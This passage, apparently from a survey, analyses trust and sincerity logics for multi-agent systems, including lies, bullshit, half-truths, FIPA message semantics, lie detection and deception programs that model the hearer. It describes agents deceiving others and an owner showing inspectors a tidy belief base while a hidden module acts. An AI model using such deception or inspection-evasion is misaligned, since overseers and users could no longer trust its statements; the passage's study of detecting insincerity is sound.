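| Trust in p and in "if p then q" gives trust in q | no | yes |

The difference over two speakers arises because trust in judgement and trust in sincerity let i draw different conclusions. Suppose one courier tells the shop that the bridge is open and another tells it that the bridge is closed. If the shop trusted the judgement of both, Liau's axiom would make it believe that the bridge is both open and closed, which is impossible if its beliefs are consistent. If the shop trusts the sincerity of both, it concludes only that the first courier believes the bridge is open and the second believes it is closed. These conclusions are consistent, although at least one courier is wrong.

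Leturc and Bonnet consider it potentially irrational that Liau's agents can trust one speaker about both p and ¬p. This criticism seems unfair, because Liau's operator also covers trust before the speaker has answered. Someone who asks a competent mechanic whether the brakes are safe is ready to believe either answer, and an extension of Liau's logic makes this explicit with the axiom J_ij p ⇒ J_ij ¬p. Liau's rules for communication still prevent the mechanic from giving both answers.

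Pearce and Uridia raise a different objection. They prove that in Liau's basic logic, J_ij p does not imply that i believes that j believes p, or even that i believes that j does not believe the opposite. For example, the shop may be certain that the van is free, that the courier has told it so, and that the courier believes the van is busy. The shop can still trust the courier's judgement about the van without violating any of Liau's axioms. Pearce and Uridia find this counter-intuitive. It is less strange if the courier merely forwards messages from its dispatcher, as the doctor does with the assistant's diagnosis. A shop that only wants to know about the van can accept such a courier, but it cannot use Liau's operator to measure sincerity.

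To bring in sincerity, Pearce and Uridia add one of two axioms to a simplified version of Liau's logic. The stronger is the same as Leturc and Bonnet's sincerity axiom, T_ij p ⇒ B_i B_j p. The weaker is

T_ij p ⇒ B_i ¬B_j ¬p

Under the weaker axiom, i believes only that j does not believe the opposite of p. This would rule out that j is lying, but not that j has no opinion on p. Pearce and Uridia also avoid assuming that agents are always aware of what they do not believe, an assumption they regard as doubtful in several settings.

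### Why trust in sincerity does not pass along a chain

A shop that has never dealt with a courier may ask a depot about it. The depot replies that it trusts the courier's sincerity about the van, and the shop trusts the depot's sincerity in saying so. The formula for this is T_ij T_jk p, where i is the shop, j is the depot, k is the courier and p is the claim about the van. It does not imply that the shop trusts the courier, or T_ik p, because the depot may sincerely believe the courier is honest and be wrong.

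It does follow that the shop believes that the depot believes that the courier believes the van is free (B_i B_j B_k p). Leturc and Bonnet's proof first applies the sincerity axiom to get B_i B_j T_jk p. In their logic, an agent that believes it trusts someone does trust them, so this reduces to B_i T_jk p. Applying the sincerity axiom again, to the depot's trust in the courier, gives B_i B_j B_k p.

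To get from there to a belief about the van, the shop must make two judgements of competence. It must believe that the depot is right about what the courier believes, which gives B_i B_k p, and then that the courier is right about the van, which gives B_i p. These are very different skills, so a depot could be an excellent judge of vans but a poor judge of couriers.

Demolombe (2024), in *Confiance dans l'information transmise par une séquence d'agents*, separates three situations, in which the receiver knows only the last agent in the chain, knows all of them, or knows one agent that can inform it about the others. If the receiver knows only the last agent, it can still accept the message by trusting that agent's validity, but it cannot tell from this whether any earlier agent was sincere.

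### Lies, bullshit and sincere mistakes

*A formal account of dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) defines several kinds of dishonest communication in a logic of belief, intention and communication. Its three basic definitions, in which I_j means "j intends that", are as follows.

| Type of statement | Definition |
|---|---|
| Sincere | C_ji p ∧ B_j p |
| Lie | C_ji p ∧ B_j ¬p ∧ I_j B_i p |
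| Bullshit | C_ji p ∧ ¬B_j p ∧ ¬B_j ¬p |

A liar believes the statement is false and intends the hearer to believe it. A bullshitter, a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, has no belief about it either way. If the speaker intends the hearer to believe the statement, the only other possibility is that the speaker believes it too.

The definition of sincere communication deliberately requires B_j p but not p, so an honest mistake, such as announcing a free van based on old records, does not count against the courier. A trust model that lowers a sincerity score for every falsehood is measuring validity instead.

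The opposite case is a lie that happens to be true. The courier thinks the van is out on another job and tells the shop that it is free, not knowing that the driver has just brought it back. This is a lie under Sakama and colleagues' definition. It is not a lie under one definition in Caminada's *Truth, Lies and BS*, because the speaker must know that the statement is false, and in Caminada's logic only truths can be known. The belief-based definition is better for measuring sincerity, because under the other one the courier's honesty would depend on whether the driver had returned, which the courier did not know.

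Some lies exploit the hearer's trust in the speaker's sincerity. Sakama and colleagues borrow an example in which a crime boss has discovered that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent and tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss wants the agent to think that he believes this, even though the agent knows it is false. In the formula, the intention I_j B_i p therefore becomes I_j B_i B_j p. The lie succeeds if the agent trusts the boss's sincerity and concludes that he believes what he said.

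A sincere agent can still mislead with true statements. John wants to marry Mary and tells her that he has a permanent position at a company. He expects her to conclude that he has a stable income, but he knows that the company is almost bankrupt and doesn't tell her. Sakama and colleagues call this a half-truth, and their definition requires the statement itself to be sincere. John lacks cooperativity because he withholds a relevant belief from Mary. A trust model could check for both sincerity and cooperativity, but it would have to limit the cooperativity check to certain topics, because a courier that told the shop everything it believed would be a nuisance.

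Sakama and colleagues rank half-truths as the mildest form of dishonesty, followed by withholding information, bullshit and lying. They propose that agents never use a worse form when a milder one would achieve the same objective. If agents follow this rule, a trustor that catches one telling a half-truth can perhaps still trust it not to lie. But the trustor would need some reason to think that an agent willing to mislead it also follows the rule. For Mary, the half-truth has much the same result as a lie.

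Bullshit is insincere without being a lie. For example, a financial consultant who is paid by the hour might advise clients to buy stocks without having any view on whether they should. The consultant satisfies the weaker of Pearce and Uridia's two axioms, because he or she does not believe that buying stocks is a bad idea, but violates the stronger one by not believing that it is a good idea either. A designer who wants to catch agents that make things up therefore needs the stronger axiom.

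How a program stores its beliefs can also affect whether it is lying or bullshitting. A courier written in a language that treats missing facts as false always has a belief about whether the van is free. If `free(van1)` is not in its belief base, it counts as believing that the van is not free, and it is lying if it announces a free van to win the job. A courier that stores negative facts explicitly and has neither `free(van1)` nor its negation would be bullshitting if it sent the same message for the same reason.

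Sakama and colleagues also prove that an agent cannot bullshit about its own beliefs. In their logic, an agent always knows whether it believes something, so it can lie about that but cannot have no opinion on it. This assumption is plausible for a program that can search its own belief base, but much less obvious for a language model.

An agent's score also depends on how a trust model divides up a message. Their logic classes a conjunction as a lie if one part is a lie and the other is an intentional sincere statement. A courier that sends ten true statements and one lie in a single message would therefore score zero out of one if the message is scored as a whole, but ten out of eleven if each statement is scored separately.

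### A change of mind

At nine, the courier tells the shop that the van is free. At ten, after checking the garage, it reports that the van was not free at nine. The courier was sincere both times because it believed each message when sending it. Yet Leturc and Bonnet's logic does not allow the shop to trust the courier's sincerity about both messages, and in the logic of Sakama and colleagues, sincerely communicating both p and ¬p is a contradiction.

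The problem is that neither logic represents time. If the van had been free at nine and busy at ten, it would be enough to put the times into the statements, since "free at nine" and "busy at ten" are compatible. That does not help here, because both of the courier's messages are about nine o'clock. The beliefs need times as well:

B_j,9 p and B_j,10 ¬p

Each message can then be compared with what the courier believed when sending it. Without this comparison, agents lose trust when they correct themselves. The police officers in Leturc and Bonnet's example would have to stop trusting a witness who remembered a detail better on the second day, and an agent that wanted to stay trusted would do best never to admit a mistake.

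The shop also has to revise its own beliefs when the correction arrives. *Trust-based belief change*, by Lorini, Jiang and Perrussel, proposes a logic in which such revisions depend on how much the hearer trusts the source. This logic covers changes in the hearer's beliefs, but a test of sincerity still needs a record of how the speaker's beliefs changed.

### Beliefs the speaker never voiced

The closure axiom is the most questionable part of Leturc and Bonnet's logic. They illustrate it with an agent that is trusted about the claim that a company's finances are excellent, which implies that the company is worth investing in. The axiom extends the trust to the second claim, and the sincerity axiom then attributes a belief in that claim to the agent, which may never have mentioned investing. Liau rejects closure for trust in judgement because trusting someone about p and about "if p then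 q" does not amount to trusting them about q.

Leturc and Bonnet reply that an artificial agent that fails to draw such a conclusion is irrational, and that it is reasonable to assume all agents in an artificial system are rational. They say the same argument applies to sincerity.

This reply assumes too much rationality, because real agents often have to act before they have drawn every conclusion from their beliefs. Suppose a courier tells the shop that it starts at nine, that it has three other jobs to finish first, that each takes seventy minutes, and that it will arrive by noon. Three jobs take until half past twelve, so the four statements cannot all be true. The courier's program stores each of them but has never added up the times. Under the closure axiom, a shop that trusts the first three statements must also trust the courier's sincerity about not arriving by noon. It therefore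 cannot trust the courier's sincerity about arriving by noon, even though the courier has only failed to do the arithmetic.

Dropping closure for trust alone would not solve the problem. Pearce and Uridia follow Liau in not requiring closure for the trust operator, but their belief operator is closed under logical consequence. If i believes that j believes p, i also believes that j believes everything that follows from p. In the logic of Sakama and colleagues, both belief and communication are closed in this way, so a speaker who communicates p also communicates all its consequences. They acknowledge that this may be too strong, compare it to the problem of logical omniscience, and leave it unresolved.

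For an agent with an explicit belief base, the designer could count only the stored facts as beliefs. The courier that never added up its times would then count as sincere, but the test would be too strict for a courier that stores `at(parcel7, depot)` and tells the shop "the parcel is at the depot or on the road". That courier would fail because the combined statement is not in its belief base. A workable test has to allow some inference, such as whatever the agent's own rules can derive within a fixed number of steps, and which of the two couriers counts as sincere depends on that limit.

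## What an outside agent can and cannot check about beliefs

To apply any limit a designer sets on inference, someone has to read the courier's belief base, and the shop usually can't. It has only the courier's message and perhaps, later, a parcel. The first widely used standards for agent messages nevertheless made the sender's beliefs part of a message's meaning, and the objections to those standards show why sincerity is hard to verify.

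### Sincerity as a rule of the language

An agent communication language is a shared set of message types, such as "inform" and "request", with a definition of each. One of the first, KQML, treated telling a fact as reporting what was in the sender's own store of knowledge, but did not require any particular form of sincerity. France Télécom's language Arcol, however, let an agent tell another agent something only if the sender believed it. This was reasonable in Arcol's original setting, where the program talked only to its own user.

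The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, or FIPA, an association of companies and universities, then carried Arcol's approach into a standard for agents in general. In the library of message types that FIPA (2002) adopted, an agent i that informs an agent j of p has to satisfy a precondition, and the message has an intended effect:

precondition: B_i p ∧ ¬B_i (Bif_j p ∨ Uif_j p)

intended effect: B_j p

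Bif_j p means that j believes either p or its opposite, and Uif_j p means that j leans one way without being certain. The sender must therefore believe what it says and must not think that the receiver already has a view on it.

FIPA defines "agree", the message that accepts a request, as an "inform" message about the sender's intention. If the shop asks for delivery by noon and the courier agrees, the courier is asserting that it intends to deliver by then. The sincerity condition therefore covers promises as well as statements of fact.

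The definitions bind any agent that uses these message types, but they cannot stop a program from sending a false message. Muller and Vercouter (2004), in *Liar Detection within Agent Communications*, point out that nobody can guarantee how the agents in an open system work internally. They therefore rewrite the condition as an obligation that an agent can break, and other agents can detect the violation.

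### Wooldridge on verification

Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, asked whether an independent observer could determine that a program respects the definitions of its language. Wooldridge (1999) restated the argument against FIPA's definitions in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*.

1. The definition of a message type constrains the sender. A program that informs others of p conforms only if it believes p.
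2. This constraint is a specification, so testing conformance means proving that the program meets its specification.
3. The specification uses a logic with operators for beliefs, intentions and other mental states.
4. The proof therefore needs a rule for working out from a program which mental states it has.
5. Nobody has such a rule for mental states of FIPA's kind.
6. So nobody can verify that a program conforms.

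Reading all of an agent's code may not reveal what the agent believes. Suppose the owner publishes all of the courier's code, which contains a table of bookings and a function that scores possible jobs. The table shows no booking for the van, but the function scores every job as if the van were busy. An observer can predict exactly what this program will do and still not know whether it believes the van is free.

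Even with a rule for identifying beliefs, not every check could be automated. FIPA's logic contains the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", and no algorithm can decide the validity of every formula in ordinary first-order logic.

### Singh's case for public meaning

Munindar Singh also criticised these standards in 1998, but started from the purpose of a standard. In his view, a standard is useless unless someone can use it to find out which agent broke the rules when an exchange between two companies' agents fails. Since vendors want to keep their designs secret, the test should rely on what other agents can observe.

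Beliefs do not meet this requirement, and Singh argues that inspecting the design would not help in general. Most practical agents have no data structure called `beliefs` where an entry such as `raining` would show that the agent believes it is raining. Without an explicit structure, anyone can claim anything about what the agent believes. Conformance then depends on the documentation, so a designer could establish it by adding the comment "This program is correct". Even when two agents do have such a structure with identical entries, they can behave differently because the rest of their code differs.

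Singh concludes that the meaning of a message should rest on public convention. Someone who bids for an item at an auction owes the price even if they never meant to pay. Likewise, a courier that promises delivery would owe the shop a delivery whatever it intended, and the shop could check whether the courier delivered. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh again objects that the beliefs of autonomous agents with different designs "cannot be uniformly determined".

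A public rule can partly stand in for sincerity. In one of Singh's examples, a seller must quote the same price to every buyer within a set period, which buyers can check by comparing quotes. But a seller could follow this rule while giving every buyer the same misleading quote, and a seller that sincerely revised its price when its costs changed would break it.

### Replies to the two arguments

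Wooldridge's 1999 paper offers a way round step 5, which is to replace belief with a kind of knowledge that any program has by definition. An agent's local state consists of the point its program has reached and the contents of its memory. The agent knows p if p is true in every state of the whole system in which its local state is the same:

K_i p holds in state g if and only if p holds in every state g′ that agent i cannot distinguish from g

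In Wooldridge's language, agent i may inform another agent of p only if K_i p holds, meaning that i knows p. A small example program sets x to 5, adds 1 until x is greater than 6, and then announces that x is greater than 6. Its memory then contains the value 7, and x is greater than 6 in every state with the same memory, so the program knows what it announces and follows the rule. An observer can prove this from the code.

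This works well for a program's own variables, but less well for facts outside the program, such as whether a van is free. The courier's records may list the van as free both when it is in the garage and when another driver has just taken it. The courier cannot tell these situations apart, so it does not know that the van is free and would break the rule by saying that it is. It would still be sincere, because it believes its records.

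The rule therefore requires more than sincerity. Knowledge in this sense implies truth, so an agent that follows the rule never informs anyone of a falsehood. An agent can break the rule by lying, by making an honest mistake, or by saying something true without sufficient grounds. Wooldridge made the definition verifiable by requiring competence as well as sincerity.

Another reply is to write agents in a language where beliefs are explicit. The language then defines what counts as a belief, which removes the difficulty at step 5 for programs written in it. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, by Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, defines messages for an agent-oriented programming language. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) use model checking, an automatic search through the states that a finite system can reach, to test whether agents written in a variant of the BDI language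 MABLE follow the definitions of their messages.

Pitt and Mamdani (2000), in *Some Legal Aspects of Inter-agent Communication*, accept that sincerity does not belong in the binding part of a standard, but would keep it as a guideline for cooperating agents. They distinguish the meaning of a message on its own from its meaning in a particular conversation or application. Singh similarly allows a particular protocol to require sincerity, provided it also gives criteria for evaluating the agent's beliefs.

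### When a belief can be checked

An outside agent can check the courier's beliefs directly if it can inspect the courier's program and state and there is an agreed rule for what counts as a belief. It also needs a record of the belief base as it stood when the courier sent the message, and the courier must not be able to change that record.

The inspector also needs to know that the program really uses these beliefs. An owner could maintain a tidy belief base for inspectors while a separate module, with access to the real bookings, chose jobs and wrote messages. Comparing the messages with the belief base would then reveal nothing about the courier's sincerity. The inspector would have to trace how the program produces its messages and confirm that the same program is running in the van. (For neural networks, finding anything that corresponds to a belief base is a research problem in itself.)

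Competing companies will rarely open their programs this far, so Singh's argument is convincing for a standard that has to settle disputes. A trust model has an easier task. The shop can hire someone else without proving that the courier lied. It only needs a reasonable estimate, which it can base on indirect evidence.

Researchers on trust call an agent's hidden qualities krypta and the observable signs of those qualities manifesta. Sincerity is one of the krypta, while messages, routes and delivery times are manifesta. A sign is evidence of sincerity only if sincere agents show it more often than insincere ones.

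### Contradictions between an agent's own statements

In Muller and Vercouter's method, an observer collects several messages from one agent, the target. The observer assumes the target sent each message sincerely and works out what the target must have believed. If these beliefs contradict each other, and the observer's own assumptions did not cause the contradiction, at least one of the messages was a lie.

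For example, a courier might tell the shop that its van is free on Friday morning and tell a bakery at the same moment that the van is busy. Anyone who saw both messages could tell that they conflict without knowing anything about the van, but each customer has only one of them. Muller and Vercouter therefore let an agent ask other agents to act as evaluators, which gather messages from observers and compare them.

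The evaluators can establish that the target lied, but they may never find out which message was the lie. Both messages may be insincere if the courier didn't know whether the van was free and told each customer whatever served its own interests.

An agent can also contradict itself without being insincere. The courier may have changed its mind between the messages, or may never have noticed that its statements conflict, as with the three jobs that could not fit into one morning. An evaluator should therefore compare statements made at about the same time and prefer direct contradictions to those that take a long calculation to find.

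Muller and Vercouter's definition of a lie is another source of false alarms. They call a message a lie if the sender does not believe that FIPA's preconditions hold, and these include that the sender does not think the receiver already has a view on the matter. Singh gives the example of a negotiator that ends with "Okay, so the price is $5" when both sides already know the price. Muller and Vercouter's definition makes this a lie, although the negotiator believes what it says. A measure of sincerity should test only whether the sender believes what it says.

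Comparing an agent's messages does not expose a lie it tells consistently. If the courier had told both the shop and the bakery that the van was free when it was not, the two messages would have matched.

### Conflict between a statement and the speaker's behaviour

Suppose the courier tells the shop that the north bridge is open, and ten minutes later sends all its own vans on a long detour over the south bridge. The detour suggests that the courier believes the north bridge is closed. Because this is evidence about the courier's belief rather than about the bridge, it can expose a lie even when the statement happens to be true. If the north bridge has just reopened and the courier hasn't heard, the shop would find that the statement was correct, but the detour would still look suspicious.

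But the shop has to make assumptions about the courier's goals and abilities to infer a belief from an action. The vans may be taking the south bridge because they have parcels to collect nearby or are too heavy for the north one. The detour is stronger evidence of the belief if the vans are light, have nothing to collect, and will be penalized for arriving late. It is weaker evidence if an hour passes before they leave, because the courier may have received fresh news about the bridge.

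An agent's behaviour can be consistent with what it says even when it doesn't believe it. Suppose a courier tells a shop that its van is free. If the courier believes this, the van may still stay in the depot all morning because no job has come in. If the courier is lying, the van may stay there because the driver is ill. The shop can tell the two cases apart only when the courier's actions would differ depending on what it believes. A courier that knows it is being observed can also act as if it believed what it said, although it may have to pay to send a van the wrong way.

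### Conflict between a statement and later observation

Most trust models compare an agent's statements with later observations. If the courier says the van is free and the shop's driver then finds the garage empty, the model lowers the courier's score. But the courier may have believed a false statement, or told a lie that happened to be true. The empty garage may not even show that the statement was false, since somebody might have taken the van after the message, or the driver might have looked in the wrong garage.

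The comparison is harder still when the statement is about quality. *A cognitive trust and reputation model for the ART testbed* (Gómez, Carbó and Benac Earle, 2008) describes how earlier models handle this. ReGreT compares an agent's recommendation with the trustor's later experience, and gives the recommender less credibility the more the two differ. A model by Abdul-Rahman and Hailes instead corrects a recommender's reports for past differences between its judgments and the trustor's.

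Gómez and colleagues object to treating the difference as dishonesty, as they did in 2007. Books, films and consulting services have no objective measure of quality, so two honest agents can rate the same service differently. If a courier advertises careful handling and the shop finds a dented box, the courier may think that handling is careful as long as the contents survive.

### A model that corrects for the gap

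Their own model, DEAR, makes no assumption about why an agent's claims differ from the trustor's experience. Its name stands for direct experience, advertisements and recommendations, the three sources it combines. It uses past gaps to correct the agent's next claim. If a_t is the quality that the agent advertised at time t, e_t the quality that the trustor experienced and w_t a weight that is smaller for older experiences, the average gap is

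Δ = Σ w_t (e_t − a_t) / Σ w_t

and the prediction is the new advertisement plus Δ, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose one courier advertises qualities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 and delivers 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7. With equal weights, the average gap is −0.2, so if the courier now advertises 0.8, the shop should expect 0.6. A second courier advertises 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 and delivers 0.4, 0.9 and 0.4. Its average gap is also −0.2, so the shop should expect 0.6 from it too if it advertises 0.8.

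DEAR separates the two couriers by attaching a confidence value to each prediction. Confidence is higher when the gaps vary less, so the shop can rely on the steady exaggerator much more than on the erratic courier. It also depends on the amount of recent evidence, measured by a quantity called intimacy, which in one version of the model follows these rules:

new observation: intimacy becomes X + ι(1 − X)

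no new observation: intimacy becomes δX

Here X is the previous value, and ι and δ lie between 0 and 1. With ι = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, intimacy rises from 0 to 0.5 after one observation and to 0.75 after a second, then falls to 0.675 if there are no observations in the next period. The shop therefore becomes less sure of a courier it has not used for a while.

Gómez and colleagues entered agents based on this model in competitions on the ART testbed, a simulation in which agents appraise art and the one with the most money at the end wins. Each agent knows some periods of painting better than others and can buy opinions from its rivals. A seller states how accurate its opinion will be and may lie about it. DEAR treats this stated accuracy as the advertisement and compares it with the opinion's actual error once the painting's true value is known.

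One version of the model won the first Spanish competition in 2006, and another won a combined game with more than 20 participants at the second competition in 2007. In separate experiments published in 2007, the model outperformed other leading models in changing environments.

The competition results are weak evidence for DEAR's treatment of gaps. Gómez and colleagues attribute the agent's success mainly to another component, which used measures such as curiosity and satisfaction to decide when to explore, and so improved the ratio of income to expenses. The competition version of the testbed also lacked the kind of changing environment in which the 2007 experiments had shown an advantage. Those experiments are better evidence, although they measure how well an agent does for itself, not whether it can identify liars.

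DEAR defines trust as confidence in another agent's skill and is not designed to identify liars. A shop that only wants to know what quality to expect may need nothing more. But the correction works only as long as the cause of the gap stays the same. A courier with an unusual idea of careful handling will probably keep it, but one that exaggerates to win jobs can exaggerate more once it notices that customers are discounting its claims. The shop will then over-trust it until the average gap reflects the change.

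### How much a gap shows

The shop can take both explanations into account by estimating how often each kind of courier shows a gap. Suppose one courier in ten misreports, and that its claims then differ noticeably from what the shop experiences 90% of the time. Sincere couriers show such a gap 20% of the time, because of mistakes or different standards. Out of 1,000 couriers, 100 misreport and 90 of these show a gap on the first job. Of the 900 sincere couriers, 180 do. The chance that a courier with one gap misreports is therefore

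0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 90/270 = 1/3

By Bayes' rule, one gap raises the shop's suspicion from 10% to 33%, but two thirds of the couriers it would accuse at this point are sincere.

The result depends heavily on how often sincere couriers show a gap. If the shop is so strict that they show one 60% of the time, a single gap raises suspicion only to about 14%. The shop could estimate this rate from couriers that allow inspection, by counting how often a claim that matched the courier's beliefs still led to a gap. But those couriers may be more careful than other sincere couriers. If so, the shop would be too suspicious of couriers that refuse inspection.

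Odds are easier to work with for repeated jobs. The initial odds that a courier is a misreporter are 1 to 9. If errors on different jobs are independent for each kind of courier, every gap multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. A second gap raises the probability to 69%, and a third to 91%. A job without a gap divides the odds by 0.8/0.1 = 8, so it outweighs one gap. A courier with one of each has only a 6% chance of being a misreporter, below the initial 10%.

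### When more gaps do not help

A sincere courier's errors may not be independent. Suppose one sincere courier in five defines careful handling differently from the shop and shows a gap on every job, while the other four never show one. Sincere couriers as a group still show gaps 20% of the time, so the first gap again raises suspicion to 33%. But a sincere courier that has shown one gap is certain to show another on its next job.

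The third column of the table is an intermediate case. One sincere courier in ten has a different standard and always shows a gap, while the others show a gap at random in one job out of nine, so the overall rate for sincere couriers is again 20%. In every column, misreporters show a gap in 90% of jobs, independently from one job to the next.

| Gaps in a row | Independent errors | Half of sincere errors from a fixed standard | All sincere errors from a fixed standard |
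|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 69% | 45% | 31% |
| 3 | 91% | 44% | 29% |
| 4 | 98% | 42% | 27% |

If a courier's standard is fixed, further gaps slightly reduce the suspicion of misreporting, because a misreporter matches by chance on one job in ten, while a sincere courier with a different standard never matches. After four gaps, a shop that wrongly treated them as independent would be 98% sure the courier was misreporting, when the correct figure was 27%.

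To learn more, the shop has to compare claims and results that a disagreement about careful handling should not affect, such as arrival times, which it can check with a clock. If sincere couriers make independent errors about arrival times 20% of the time and misreporters show gaps 90% of the time, one gap in arrival times would raise the probability of misreporting from 33% to 69%.

Asking more customers helps only if their observations don't share the same fault. Five shops might each report that the courier arrived twenty minutes later than it claimed. If all five take the time from the same server, and its clock is twenty minutes fast, that one error explains all five reports, and they add no evidence about the courier's sincerity.

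## Judging an assertion by the speaker's incentives

All the checks so far compare a message with another message, an action or a later observation. A hearer that has none of these can still consider what the speaker would gain by lying.

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee took this approach in 1993, in *Toward a Theory of Honesty and Trust among Communicating Autonomous Agents*. Their agents do not assume that messages are true, or that hearers will believe them. A speaker sends a message if it expects to gain, and the hearer can work through the speaker's calculation to judge whether the message is likely to be true.

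### A message that is not worth faking

In the first example of the 1993 paper, one agent knows of a goal that is hidden from the other. Telling the other about it is worth 2 to the speaker if the hearer believes the message and 0 otherwise. The speaker would gain nothing by sending a false message, so the hearer can believe what it is told.

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (2001), in *Rational Communication in Multi-Agent Environments*, set out the payoffs of a similar case in full. Two robots, R1 and R2, are gathering information on a joint mission. An observation from point P1 is worth 2 and one from P2 is worth 4, but trees probably hide P2 from R2. Reaching P1 costs R1 1 and R2 2, and reaching P2 costs R1 2 and R2 1. Each robot wants the highest total value of observations, less its own travel cost. R1's payoffs are therefore:

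| | R2 goes to P1 | R2 goes to P2 | R2 stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 goes to P1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| R1 goes to P2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| R1 stays put | 2 | 4 | 0 |

R1 thinks there is a 10% chance that R2 can see P2 and will go there, and a 90% chance that R2 will stay put. If R1 says nothing, its best choice is to go to P2 itself, for a payoff of 2, because going to P1 has an expected payoff of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4.

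The value of a message M to the speaker is the change it makes to the speaker's prospects:

U(M) = best expected payoff after sending M − best expected payoff before

If R1 tells R2 about P2 and R2 believes the message, R2 goes to P2, and R1 goes to P1 and gets 5. The message is then worth 5 − 2 = 3. If R2 ignores the message, it is worth 0.

Now suppose there is nothing behind the trees. Without a message, R2 stays put and R1 gets 1 by going to P1. If R1 lies and R2 believes it, R2 walks into the trees and finds nothing, while R1 still gets 1. The lie is worth 0, and agents in this framework send only messages that gain them something. R2 can therefore treat the message as sincere without any access to R1's beliefs. (It still has to trust R1's competence, since R1 may be wrong about what is behind the trees.)

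### Messages about intentions

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee call a message that describes the world, such as the one about P2, a modelling message. They call a message about what the speaker will do an intentional message. To judge an intentional message, the hearer has to ask whether the speaker would still want to do what it said once the hearer had relied on the message.

Suppose R2 can see both points, and R1 says it will go to P1. If R2 relies on this and goes to P2, R1 gets 5 by going to P1, 2 by also going to P2, and 4 by staying put. R1 has no reason to break its word, so R2 can believe it.

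In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate is useless. Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The promise is therefore not credible, and even a hearer who believed it would still do better by defecting.

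This conclusion holds for a single encounter. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's 2001 calculation, by design, counts only a message's immediate effects. If a lie gains a courier 2 today but loses it five later jobs worth 1 each, the courier does better by telling the truth, and a shop that considered only today's payoffs would be wrong to disbelieve the courier.

### When true and false messages both pay

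In another example in the 1993 paper, a speaker invents a goal and benefits from the lie. The same can happen between rival couriers. Suppose a job worth 4 is waiting at the harbour and courier B is closer to it than courier A. A tells B that there is a better job at the airport, which A could not reach in time. If B believes this and leaves, A gets the harbour job, whether or not the airport job exists.

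Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee admit this limit in 1993: sending a message may be rational both when it is true and when it is false. Bayes' rule shows what the hearer can then conclude. Let π be the probability the hearer gave the claim beforehand, and q the chance that the speaker would send the message if it were false. If the speaker would certainly send it when true, the probability after hearing it is

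π / (π + (1 − π)q)

If q = 0, this equals 1 and B can be certain that the message is sincere. If q = 1, it equals π and B has learned nothing about the airport.

This problem can arise even with the robots. Suppose P2 exists but is worth only 0.5. If R1 says so, R2 stays put, because the trip would reduce its payoff by 1, and R1 gets 1 from P1. If R1 claims that P2 is worth 4, R2 goes, and R1 gets 2 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. R1's incentives therefore support its claim that something is behind the trees, but not its claim about the value.

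Economists study such messages as cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) defines as costless, non-binding communication that has no direct effect on payoffs and whose truthfulness cannot be enforced. Cheap talk always allows a "babbling" outcome, in which hearers ignore every message and speakers have no reason to make them informative. Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can be informative if the speaker's and hearer's interests are close enough.

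Their model also explains why a vague message can be more credible than a precise one. Suppose a courier will arrive in 0 to 60 minutes, with every time equally likely, and only the courier knows when. The shop wants its staff at the door when the courier arrives, but the courier wants them there five minutes earlier. If the shop believed precise times, a courier due in 38 minutes would say 33. Now suppose the courier can say only "within 40 minutes" or "more than 40 minutes", and the shop plans for the middle of the range, 20 or 50. A courier due in 38 minutes wants staff there at 33, which is closer to 20 than to 50, so it truthfully says "within 40 minutes". One due in 42 minutes wants them there at 37, which is closer to 50, so it truthfully says "more than 40 minutes".

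### Mistakes about the speaker's payoffs

This assumes that the hearer knows what the speaker stands to gain. Suppose a courier tells the shop's driver that the north bridge is closed. The driver had thought this 10% likely and cannot see how the courier would benefit from a false report, so the driver sets q at 0 and becomes certain. But the courier's owner collects the tolls on the south bridge, so the courier would have sent the message whether or not the north bridge was closed, and the correct probability is still 10%.

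A small doubt about the payoffs makes a large difference. If the driver allows a 5% chance of a hidden interest like this one, the probability that the bridge is closed is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 69%. With a 20% chance, it is 36%. But a driver who wrongly suspects the courier of owning the toll road may ignore a true warning.

A speaker can also cause the error. In *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), a sender makes repeated offers to a receiver that is trying to infer what type of agent it faces. The sender first imitates an agent that makes random offers. Once the receiver believes the sender is random, the sender exploits it, and the receiver struggles to notice because a random agent is equally likely to make any offer.

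### Speakers that model the hearer

A deceiver can anticipate how the hearer will reason. Oey, Schachner and Vul argue in *Designing good deception* that people do this when they lie, weighing what they could gain against what a rational partner would find plausible.

Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues built a program that works this way, described in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019). Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. The deceiver, Donald, knows some of the beliefs of the questioner, Ivan. Donald simulates what Ivan would conclude from each possible answer and picks one that would lead Ivan to the false conclusion Donald wants. Donald then estimates the chance of success by multiplying together Ivan's trust, its own skill at reading that trust, and its confidence in its model of Ivan.

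In the worked run, the estimate is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.26. Donald is cautious and attempts deception only if the estimate is at least 0.75, so it tells the truth. But Ivan is sceptical and accepts an answer only if its trust is at least 0.75. It therefore takes the true answer for a lie, believes the opposite, and reaches the false conclusion that Donald had wanted.

Ivan mistakenly treats a distrusted message as evidence for its opposite. That makes sense only if the speaker is more likely to send the message when it is false than when it is true. Otherwise, a hearer that doubts a message should go back to what it believed before.

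### A test on human lies

Diplomacy is a board game in which players negotiate privately and then reveal their moves simultaneously, so they have many opportunities to lie. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, tested whether payoffs help to detect the lies. They used the value function of CICERO, a program that plays the game at a human level, to estimate three quantities for each proposal:

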